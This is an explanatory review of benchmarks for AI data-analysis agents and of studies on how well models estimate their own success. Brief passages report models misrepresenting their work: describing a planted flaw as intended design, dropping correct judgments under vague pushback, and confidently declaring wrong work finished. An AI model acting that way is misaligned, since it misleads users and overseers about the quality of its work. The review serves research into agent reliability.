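Some benchmarks try to reproduce the conditions of most files that people give to an agent, which are large, untidy and spread over several tables but contain no planted trick. The agent receives the files and a question, explores the data with code and returns an answer, which a script or another model compares with the correct one. The agent can usually open everything it needs, so if its answer is wrong, it has probably misinterpreted the data.

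### From messy data to a score

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Data Agent Benchmark, based on interviews with six companies building data agents. It has 104 questions about 17 datasets, such as how many Defense Department contracts were worth more than $1 million. Company data are confidential, so the researchers took public data and made them messier in ways the companies had described. They split the tables across at least two databases and often made the identifiers linking the tables hard to match. They also moved facts such as publication dates out of their own columns and into sentences. In the contract data, an amount of $1.5 million might appear as "1500000", "1.5M" or "$1,050,000 + $450,000".

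Each agent tried every question five times. GPT-5.5 did best and was right 57% of the time, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 48%. On about 30% of the questions, even the best agent failed all five times.

*AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates customer reviews, advertising images and support documents from a set of facts about three imaginary companies, so the answers to its 58 questions are known in advance. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) uses real government tables with an average of 210,000 rows. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) asks for reports on open-ended business questions and has a model grade them against a detailed marking guide. *OGDA* (Zhang, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) runs agents on KramaBench, an existing set of 104 tasks over about 1,700 files. It introduces a system, also called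 OGDA, that builds a map of what the files contain and makes the agent consult the map before reading the files.

| Benchmark | Reported by | Best result | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Agent Benchmark | Ma and colleagues | 57% of answers right | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
| AvalancheBench | Kłeczek and colleagues | 82% of points | GPT-5.6 Sol in Snowflake's CoCo |
| DataGovBench | Hasegawa and colleagues | 39% of question sets entirely right | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
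| KramaBench | Zhang and colleagues | 73% average answer score | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with OGDA |
| DAComp, open-ended analysis | Lei and colleagues | 51 out of 100 | GPT-5 |

These scores are little evidence of how reliable an agent would be on somebody's own files, because they depend heavily on the questions and the scoring. Hasegawa and colleagues dropped any question on which four older models all gave the same answer, considering it too easy. Their main score also counts a multi-part question as correct only if every part is right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 39% by that measure but 53% when each part counted separately. Scores also vary with the harness. On AvalancheBench, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 75% of the points in CoCo, an agent from the data company Snowflake, and 67% in Claude Code. None of the five studies tested GPT-6 Astra or a Claude Fable model, so newer agents may well do better.

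Error studies are more informative. Researchers read the logs of failed runs to find where each one went wrong, which can show whether an agent opened the wrong table, misunderstood the question or wrote faulty code.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 196 runs that ended in a wrong answer. In 57% of them, the agent had a sound plan and the right data but made a mistake in the code. In 31%, the plan would have given a wrong answer even if the agent had carried it out perfectly. In 11%, the agent used the wrong data.

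The coding mistakes were often small. To find a book's year of publication, one script took any four-digit number beginning with 19 or 20, so for a book from 2004 it could pick 1932 out of the ISBN. In a set of cancer data, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", so the script recorded the wrong sex. One faulty plan was to read only 200 reviews and 500 books, although the agent had access to all of them and nobody had asked for a limit.

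In AvalancheBench, Kłeczek and colleagues examined 252 answers that did not get full marks. Misreading what the question required accounted for 51.5% of the lost points. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found that complaints about a defective cotton tank top had peaked from June to September. The next question asked about sales in the peak period, but the agent used April to September, the full period of the defect. In two other runs, it used the correct months.

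The table sets these results beside those of DAComp. The columns match only roughly, because each study drew up its own categories.

| Error study | Wrong aim or plan | Work done wrongly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-5 as judge | 31% | 57% | 11% wrong data |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.4 as judge | 42% | 44% | 13% wrong data |
| Kłeczek and colleagues | 51.5% | 46.9% | 1.7% wrong conclusions |
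| Lei and colleagues | 21% | 59% | 20% weak or missing conclusions |

The studies appear to disagree about whether agents fail mostly because they misunderstand the task or because they make mistakes in carrying it out. The difference matters because a clearer question would help with misunderstandings but would not fix a faulty search pattern.

### One error under three classifications

In one DAComp task, the agent had to select records by educational requirement. The table had a column for this, but the marking guide also required the agent to search the free-text job descriptions. The agent did not search them and analyzed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, a shortfall of 23%. It got one point out of four for this step.

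A reader would have little reason to suspect a problem in the agent's report. More than 9,000 records is a large sample, and the filter on the first column worked correctly. But jobs that mention education only in the description may differ from the rest, for instance because certain employers leave the column blank. If so, every average and comparison in the report would be somewhat off. Counting the blank cells in the education column and reading a few matching descriptions would probably have revealed the problem.

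Lei and colleagues call this a planning error because the second search was missing from the agent's plan. In the Data Agent Benchmark, it might count as a wrong choice of data, since that category's examples include an agent that looked for a book's language in the wrong columns. In AvalancheBench, it could count as misreading the requirement, which covers misjudging what to include.

Mistakes with averages are just as hard to classify. Suppose one book has a single five-star review and another has 99 three-star reviews. The average of all the reviews is 3.02, but the average of the two books' averages is 4. Ma and colleagues treat a run that averaged the averages as an incorrect plan, yet their instructions to the judge give dividing by the number of items instead of the number of records as an example of incorrect implementation. In DAComp, an agent took a simple average of prices where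 the guide required a weighted one, and this counts as an execution error.

### Why the shares differ

The choice of judge accounts for part of the disagreement. When GPT-5.4 classified the same runs as GPT-5, the share of faulty plans rose from 31% to 42%, which cuts the gap with AvalancheBench's 51.5% from about 20 points to about 10. One of the researchers checked 30 of GPT-5's classifications and fully agreed with 20. Ma and colleagues stress that both judges found implementation faults to be the most common, but GPT-5.4's figures are nearly equal, at 44% for implementation and 42% for planning.

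The rules for assigning a cause to a failure also differ. Kłeczek and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, so a run with both a misread question and faulty code counts as a misreading. The judge in the Data Agent Benchmark instead picks the category that best explains the wrong answer. More failures will tend to be classed as misunderstandings under the first rule.

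The tasks probably matter most. A question about contracts above $1 million leaves little room for misunderstanding, but finding the amounts in deliberately garbled text is hard. AvalancheBench includes requests such as building a visitor segmentation "you would actually use", which leave far more for the agent to work out. Errors also differed among its three tasks. Keyword matching caused the largest losses with the support documents, while misread requirements caused most of the small losses with the customer reviews. Each task had the same main cause of failure in all four combinations of model and software analyzed, which suggests that the task affected the type of error more than the agent did.

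Zhang and colleagues provide similar evidence. They used the same categories to classify why one system lost credit on two benchmarks. On KramaBench, the most common reason was misinterpreting the task, at 32%. On DiscoveryBench, where agents propose scientific hypotheses, it was a mismatch between the answer and how the benchmark graded it, at 40%.

Weak or missing conclusions have a 20% share in DAComp, against 1.7% in AvalancheBench, because DAComp grades whole reports, partly on their insight. In one task about students with suicidal thoughts, the agent calculated every figure correctly but lost credit because it only repeated the numbers and left out a safety disclaimer. AvalancheBench's questions each have one correct answer, so an agent with the right facts can make few further mistakes.

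### Matching patterns instead of reading

The studies describe similar mistakes but often name them differently. One common mistake is that agents search for patterns in text that they would have to read. In the Data Agent Benchmark, all the agents relied on search patterns to extract facts from sentences. They answered no patent questions correctly in the main experiment, because their patterns did not cover dates written in forms such as "March the 18th, 2019". In AvalancheBench, shortcuts of this kind accounted for 22.8% of the lost points. One question required agents to use the meaning of support tickets to find those that cited the wrong document. All four combinations matched keywords and reference codes instead and missed the most common type of wrong citation.

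A language model can easily read a sentence with an unusual date. The agents failed because they relied on a script, which finds only what its author anticipated. Using code therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent has taken account of the contents of the data.

AvalancheBench gave agents database commands that have a language model read each text or image. Of the points the agents lost, 36.3% were due to misusing or avoiding these commands and only 2.5% to wrong output from them. Snowflake sells the commands and employs most of the researchers, so it has an interest in finding the agents at fault rather than the commands. It has published the data, questions and reference answers, so others can check the result.

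In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues gave the agents hints about how the data were damaged. Removing the hints changed average accuracy by no more than four points for any agent. On the contract data, without hints, Claude and Gemini made far fewer tool calls, and the agents failed to discover the damaged identifiers. But these two models were no more accurate with the hints, so knowing about the damage was evidently not enough to repair it.

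Choosing the wrong data was a much smaller problem, accounting for 11–13% of wrong runs in the Data Agent Benchmark. In DataGovBench, picking the wrong table caused 4.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors. Finding the right files may be harder in a large collection like KramaBench. A simple coding agent with GPT-6 Luna gave an answer for all 104 tasks, but in 42 of them Zhang and colleagues found no sign in its saved code that it had read any of the required files. It may have read some in a few of those tasks, because their method could miss files that the code opened indirectly.

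### Counting the same people twice

The most common error in DataGovBench, at 32.4%, was failing to apply a condition that the question leaves unstated. Hasegawa and colleagues give the example of a population table with rows for males, females and the total, where a model can make the same mistake as with the total row in the sales table earlier. They give no figures, but in an invented town of 4,000 males and 4,000 females, adding up all three rows would give a population of 16,000 instead of 8,000.

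| Sex | Residents |
|---|---|
| Male | 480 |
| Female | 520 |
| Total | 1,000 |

A script that adds up the column counts each of the 1,000 residents twice and reports 2,000. If the table also splits each row into children, adults and all ages, the script counts everybody four times and reports 4,000.

The user is unlikely to tell the agent not to add the total to its own parts, so the agent has to work this out from the labels. It could also check the numbers, since 480 and 520 add up to 1,000.

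Hasegawa and colleagues tried different ways of showing the tables to a model before it wrote its code. With the first ten rows, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 31% of the question sets correctly. Adding a description of the columns and up to 200 rows lowered this to 27.5%. A compact summary that listed all the categories in a column, and so would show "male", "female" and "total" together, raised it to 36%. However, the agent in the error study already had these summaries, and unstated conditions were still its most common problem. Seeing the three labels together was not always enough for the model to treat "total" as the sum of the other two.

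### How one error spreads

Errors like these can affect much more than one figure. Kłeczek and colleagues named their benchmark after this effect. They give the agent all the questions about a company at once, as a manager might when ordering a report, and trace which answers reuse an earlier result.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 had to group a travel agency's advertising images by subject. It described a single image, wrote twelve generic labels and sorted all the images by them. The resulting grouping missed at least two of the six real groups. Four later answers about audiences, budgets and creative strategy relied on it and also lost marks.

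Chains in which one error led to others accounted for 42.2% of all lost points, and the inherited errors lost about twice as many points as the original ones. The sections of a report may therefore agree with one another because they repeat the same mistake. Someone with little time to check an agent's work should start with the groupings and filters that the rest of the analysis depends on.

### When the benchmark is wrong

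An agent can also lose marks for a correct answer. ELT-Bench tests whether agents can load raw data into a database and turn it into specified tables. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 660 columns where an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced values that didn't match the reference answers. Claude Opus 4.5 investigated each mismatch, and a data engineer reviewed all the reports. The study traced 218 of the mismatches (33%) to the benchmark itself.

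In 156 of these columns, the agent's values were right, but the scoring script rejected their format. For example, the agent gave a country's economic growth rate as 0.0441, where the reference had 4.41, the same rate as a percentage. Another 32 columns had ambiguous descriptions. One was for a soccer team's wins in "the 2010 season", which could mean the season that ended in 2010 or the one that began then. The agent used the first meaning and the reference used the second.

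In the remaining 30 columns, no reasonable reading of the task led to the reference answer. One column was supposed to mark posts by the most influential user of a website. The reference answer marked users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th, and left out users with scores above 87,000. Three engineers wrote their own solutions for these columns, and any two engineers agreed on only 58% on average. The researchers removed the columns because they could not establish a correct answer.

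Removing the 30 columns and improving the scoring script raised the same agent's score from 46 to 66 of 203 tables (22.7% to 32.5%). The rise is modest because a table passes only if every column matches, and many tables also contained real errors. The agent was still responsible for 442 of the 660 mismatches. It had used the wrong data in only 38 of those 442, which fits the low figures for wrong data in the other studies.

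The 33% figure comes from one benchmark and shouldn't be applied to the others. Two researchers independently solved every question in the Data Agent Benchmark and settled their disagreements. Still, Ma and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in more than half of the questions in two well-known database benchmarks, so the problem is not unusual.

Wrong reference answers also affect error studies. In the Data Agent Benchmark, the instructions state that the run failed and require the judge to choose at least one of the agent's possible mistakes. If the reference answer were wrong, the judge would have to invent a fault in a correct analysis. The categories that Zhang and colleagues use handle this better because they include answers that are right or nearly right but lose credit for their form, their scope or the way the benchmark grades them.

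### Right answers from the wrong column

The opposite error is harder to find, because nobody investigates an answer that matches. A KramaBench task analyzed by Zhang and colleagues nearly produced one. The question asked for the amount of calcium in the sediment sample with the lowest measure of dust. If two samples tied, the agent had to take the one with the lower "wet-dry index". Two did tie, but the agent's script compared their ages instead.

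| | Age, used by mistake | Wet-dry index | Calcium (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 2688.5 | 0.3968 | 197,141 |
| Second sample | 2689.0 | 0.0599 | 207,879 |

The age column selects the first sample and the index selects the second. The agent noticed that it was using the wrong column and corrected itself before answering. If the two index values had been swapped, both columns would have selected the first sample, and an answer based on the wrong column would have received full marks. When two samples are tied, an unrelated column will pick the right one about half the time.

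Double counting can go unnoticed in the same way. If every town's figures include a total row, adding up all the rows doubles every population, but the largest town still comes out largest. An agent could correctly name the largest town and then report twice the true figure when asked for its population.

One AvalancheBench question asked which customer problems had no approved documentation, and the answers from several runs included two wrong problems along with the two right ones. A later question required only the solutions for the two right ones, so the same faulty list earned full marks there.

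KramaBench also scores how many of the expected steps appear in the agent's code. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OGDA scored 73% for its answers but only 50% for these steps. If an agent could answer well only by completing every expected step, the step score would be at least as high as the answer score, so OGDA often reached correct answers without the analysis the benchmark's designers expected. The gap doesn't measure luck, because some of the missing steps may reflect a different but valid method and a model did the scoring.

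Scoring rules can hide errors too. The scripts in the Data Agent Benchmark accept any response that contains the complete correct answer, even if it also includes wrong information. An agent that lists 20 books when only 15 qualify would pass if all 15 were among them. Checking for extra items would catch this, but not a lucky choice of column. To catch that, a tester would have to alter the data, as with the sales table, perhaps by swapping the two wet-dry values.

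## How well models judge their own success

A user who cannot check a model's answer can ask the model how likely the answer is to be right. If these estimates were reliable, the user could accept the confident answers and spend more time on the doubtful ones. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced this method and tested whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Later researchers extended the method to agents by asking for the probability that an agent will complete a whole task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and comparing this estimate with the results of tests the agent has not seen.

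A model's estimates of its chance of success should be *calibrated*, meaning that it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance. They should also *discriminate*, meaning that they are higher for tasks where it succeeds than for tasks where it fails. A model can have either property without the other, and a remedy that improves one may not improve the other.

### Four measures on ten invented tasks

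Suppose an agent answers ten questions about spreadsheets and estimates its chance of success on each.

| Estimate | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

In the formulas below, p is the estimate for a question, written as a fraction, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and N is the number of questions. *Overconfidence* is the average estimate minus the success rate:

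overconfidence = mean of p − mean of y

The average estimate is 80% and the agent got half the answers right, so its overconfidence is 30 percentage points.

This measure can hide errors, because estimates that are too high cancel out those that are too low. Researchers therefore also use the *expected calibration error*. They put similar estimates into groups, find the gap between estimate and success in each group, ignore its sign, and average the gaps according to the size n of each group:

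calibration error = sum over groups of (n ÷ N) × |mean of p − mean of y|

The agent was right on 60% of the questions it answered with 90% confidence, and on 40% of those it answered with 70% confidence. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 30 percentage points in both groups, so its calibration error is 0.30.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between estimate and result, and lower is better:

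Brier score = sum of (p − y)² ÷ N

A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. For the ten questions, the score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) ÷ 10, or 0.33.

Discrimination has its own measure, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It pairs every success with every failure and counts how often the success had the higher estimate, with a tie counting as half:

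AUROC = (pairs with the success higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the five successes with each of the five failures gives 25 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 9 pairs and ties in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 6) ÷ 25, or 0.60. Random estimates would average 0.50, and ranking every success above every failure would give 1.

Now suppose somebody lowers every estimate by 30 points, to 60% and 40%. The last column shows an agent that says 50% every time.

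| Measure | Original estimates | All 30 points lower | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 30 points | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Lowering the estimates makes the calibration perfect but doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.60 and the agent is no better at picking out its wrong answers. An agent that always says 50% is also perfectly calibrated here, but its estimates are useless for deciding which answers to check.

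The correction can still improve decisions. If a right answer earns a dollar and a wrong one costs a dollar, an agent should attempt any question with an estimate above 50%. With the original estimates, it would attempt all ten questions and earn nothing. With the lower ones, it would attempt only the five at 60% and earn a dollar. But working out how far to lower the estimates requires earlier tasks with known results.

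### Estimates for 100 coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. The solutions average 107 lines across about four files. For each task, one agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the patch would succeed. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

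The researchers asked for estimates at different stages. Before the work, the estimating agent had only the task and the original code. During the work, it got a record of progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterward, it reviewed the finished patch. In another version of this review, the researchers told it to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
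| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success at both stages. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks put it below 30%. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The best estimates, Claude's after a bug search, scored 0.26.

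### Why the finished patch did not help

For all three models, the AUROC of the estimates was slightly lower after the work than before it, even though the agent could by then read the solution. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from what makes the task difficult. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on an exact internal name that it could not look up. After reading the patch, it raised the estimate to 82% because the logic "seems sound", but the patch failed.

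The example fits their explanation, but the statistical evidence is too weak to confirm it. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All three models changed in the same direction, but if either direction were equally likely, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, so all its comparisons are based on few successes. The study convincingly shows that the models were overconfident, but it only suggests that reading the patch made discrimination worse.

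The models' average estimates of their chance of success fell between the first and last checkpoints during the work, from 67% to 47% for GPT, 87% to 67% for Gemini and 58% to 17% for Claude. Estimates fell on both successful and failed tasks, so a fall was not a reliable warning of failure. Claude's fell slightly further on the tasks that succeeded, by 46 points compared with 38 on those that failed.

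Claude's last estimate during the work was 10 points too low, but its estimate from the finished patch was 34 points too high. The wording of the instructions may have contributed to this difference, since a model's estimate may depend as much on the question as on the work. During the work, Claude was asked about signs of confusion. For the review, it was shown a patch and asked whether it was correct.

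### What a search for bugs changed

The instruction to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points and sometimes uncovered a real fault. One patch was supposed to make a library catalog return an extra identifier, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch 25%. The longer search cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

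For GPT, however, the instruction lowered the estimates by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, almost the uniform reduction from the ten-question example. A simpler correction, *Platt scaling*, worked much better. It uses known results to fit an S-shaped curve that converts a model's estimates into probabilities. This reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. The study does not mention a separate set of tasks for fitting the curve, so the curve might do worse on new tasks. Platt scaling also cannot improve discrimination, because it keeps the estimates in the same order.

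For the other two models, the bug search may have added information. It lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These differences could still be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

### Estimates by the agent doing the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran larger experiments on somewhat older models. In the first, they showed models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of solving each one, without letting them attempt a solution. The instructions warned that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake". The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

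Every model tested overestimated its success, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and the earlier contracts and results stayed in its context window. The 512 sequences covered every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect prediction would earn 50 cents per contract.

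By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept about half of the contracts it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and kept earning roughly nothing. The models whose profits rose most became only slightly better at telling which tasks they would complete. They earned more because they accepted fewer contracts, as in the dollar example above. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, even after a run of failures.

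Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were close to rational given their own estimates. A model that gave a high chance of success also acted accordingly when it had something to lose, which suggests that the models used the estimates they stated when making decisions.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after the work than at the first step. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

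Together with the 100-task study, this gives no general rule about when to ask a model to judge its success. Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident when it watched another copy of itself at work, whereas the Sonnet models became more confident about their own progress. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tests agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, found that all eight of its models judged the outcome more accurately afterward than beforehand, but still generally overestimated how much they had completed.

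### Results from newer models

Several studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that overconfidence is still common but varies widely between models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then score their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests gave the true score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s when it had passed fewer than half the tests.

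Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86 for two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. This is weak evidence of modesty, because its average score was 96.8, which left it almost no room to overrate itself. A model that gave itself 86 every time would get a similar result without judging its work. On one program that went badly, both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol guessed around 70 when the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

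Smaller models tend to judge their own success less accurately. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, overestimated its chances by 13 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 points. On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its estimates, but by less than its success rate fell.

Models can also be well calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and a calibration error of 0.069. The one person who took the same test scored 0.105 and 0.053. This result does not carry over to every kind of work, and one person's scores are little evidence of how well people in general would do.

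### Confidence in answers about supplied data

Most of these studies test models on code because hidden tests can show whether it works. A few ask models how confident they are in their answers about documents, tables or images. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In the "clean" version, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, while the "buried" version added many irrelevant ones.

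| Model and folder | Answers with 90–100% confidence | Their average confidence | Share of them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, clean | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, buried | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, clean | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer in the clean version a confidence of at least 90%, so a user could not have used its confidence to choose which answers to check. Fable 5's confidence varied more. In the buried version, Fable 5 gave six answers a confidence below 60%, and only one of them was right. Counting estimates in the same range as ties gives an AUROC for the buried version of roughly 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

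The scoring makes these figures uncertain. Sánchez reports that the grading program rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as a different date style. Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the buried version were given with at least 80% confidence, but a provisional rescoring reduced this to about half. Models were confidently wrong fairly often under either scoring, but GPT-5.6 Sol may be better calibrated than the table suggests.

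*EarthRecord* (2026) found an even larger difference between models on questions about satellite data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.84, which is high enough to help users decide which answers to check. Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Luna had between 0.63 and 0.67. Gemini 3 Flash was 25.7 points less accurate on mapping questions than on questions it could answer by computation, but its confidence was only 3 points lower. It also never declined a question that had an answer, and users are least likely to notice errors that come with so little warning.

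For questions about tables, comparing several of a model's answers seems to give a better confidence estimate than asking the model for a percentage. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models, including the older GPT-4o, and found all of them severely overconfident. It then presented the same table in different formats and used the agreement between the answers as the confidence estimate. This cut calibration error by 45–63%.

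*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that rewriting a table without changing its meaning sometimes reversed a model's decision. The model's stated confidence was the worst predictor of which decisions would change. Asking the model ten times and counting how often it repeated its decision was more informative. Agreement doesn't show that a decision is correct, though, since a model that mistakenly includes the total row in every format will be wrong each time.

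### Whether a second look catches the error

If a model's percentage is unreliable, the user might instead ask it to review its work, or give the work to another model. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested both in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of code, half correct and half wrong, from all ten models including itself. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

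The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Strictness is like the 30-point reduction in the ten-question example, because it changes how often a reviewer objects but not how well it distinguishes correct code from wrong code. A user who switched from a lenient reviewer to a strict one would catch more errors but also reject a lot of correct code.

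The test was in one respect harder than an ordinary review, because the wrong code came from agents that had already run their own tests and declared the work finished. The errors they could easily find were probably gone. But users face the same situation when an agent hands over its work.

Outside feedback helped more. In the main experiment, agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. Without feedback, they completed 51% of the chains. When they were told only that verification had failed after each failed request, and given one chance to repair the work, they completed 59%. Starting again without the message did not help. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. The repairs also broke working features, raising the share of chains in which this happened by 3 to 9 percentage points.

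Someone with a spreadsheet can often supply this kind of information without knowing the answer. For example, if the agent reports regional shares that add up to 50%, pointing this out gives it a fact to work with, while asking whether it is sure does not.

A vague challenge may lead a model to abandon correct judgments. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had five Gemini models judge whether code met each of its requirements, then complained without identifying a fault. The complaint lowered the models' confidence by about the same amount whether or not the requirement was met. They reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement was met. This fell to 0.02% when they recorded their judgments before reading the complaint and had a rule for when to stand by them.

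Bui also tried a form of self-review that worked better. The model drafted an answer, listed the claims that answer depended on, and rechecked the one it was least sure of. On a set of very hard academic questions, this reduced overconfidence by 11 to 21 points and raised accuracy by one to five. In coding, an ordinary review together with saved checkpoints accounted for five of the six extra tasks solved. Bui works for Google and tested only Google's models, so the method may not work as well on other companies' models.

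These results are more consistent than they look. Bui found that models gave much better estimates for a single requirement than for a whole patch, which can fail because of one missed case. Asking an agent whether it left out the total row is therefore probably more useful than asking whether the analysis is correct, especially if the agent has to show the relevant line of code.

Models may also be more overconfident in an answer when it is presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. Since only one option can be right, the ratings should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between about 198% and 315% when the option appeared as the model's own answer, and between 135% and 243% when it appeared as the user's.

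Adding more reviewers does not necessarily correct overoptimism. In the 100-task study, the three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks before starting work, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. They agreed because they nearly always predicted success. When they were told to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

Training could eventually improve models' judgments of their own success more than instructions do. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for confidence that matched the outcome. The models got better at predicting which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. That would help someone decide which tasks to delegate, but not whether to trust a model's report on a particular attempt.

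### Confidence about having read the file

Other published error rates sound similar but measure different things. AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, covers factual questions on 42 topics. According to Anthropic, which also runs the test, the model has no search or other tools, and each reply counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Artificial Analysis calculates the error rate as the share of incorrect replies among all replies that were not correct. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

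A model can have a rate of 50% when only one in nine of its answers is wrong, for example if it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. The test measures guessing about facts recalled from training. A model could be careful about those and still describe an attachment that is missing as if it were there, because the two situations call for different checks. The way developers score such tests may encourage guessing in general.

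Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also includes a test of whether models summarize their code honestly. The test counts false statements about finished work. It does not measure how well models estimate the probability that the work is correct, so a model could truthfully report every step of an analysis and still be far too sure of the result.

In a companion test in the same card, which is closer to data analysis, the model gets a dataset and existing code with a planted flaw, such as missing values that the code turns into zeros. Mythos 5 identified the flaw every time, but it was more likely than Opus 4.8 to describe it as a deliberate design choice. Anthropic calls these "toy" tests and considers them less informative about long tasks. The top score of 16% on bluffbench2, which hides subtler faults among routine work, supports that caution.

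None of these measures isolates a model's confidence that it has read the data. An estimate of 70% might reflect doubts about the file, the question, the calculation or the hidden tests. The comparison of clean and buried folders comes closest. But both folders contained the relevant documents, and the researcher could not tell whether a wrong answer came from missing a document or misreading it.

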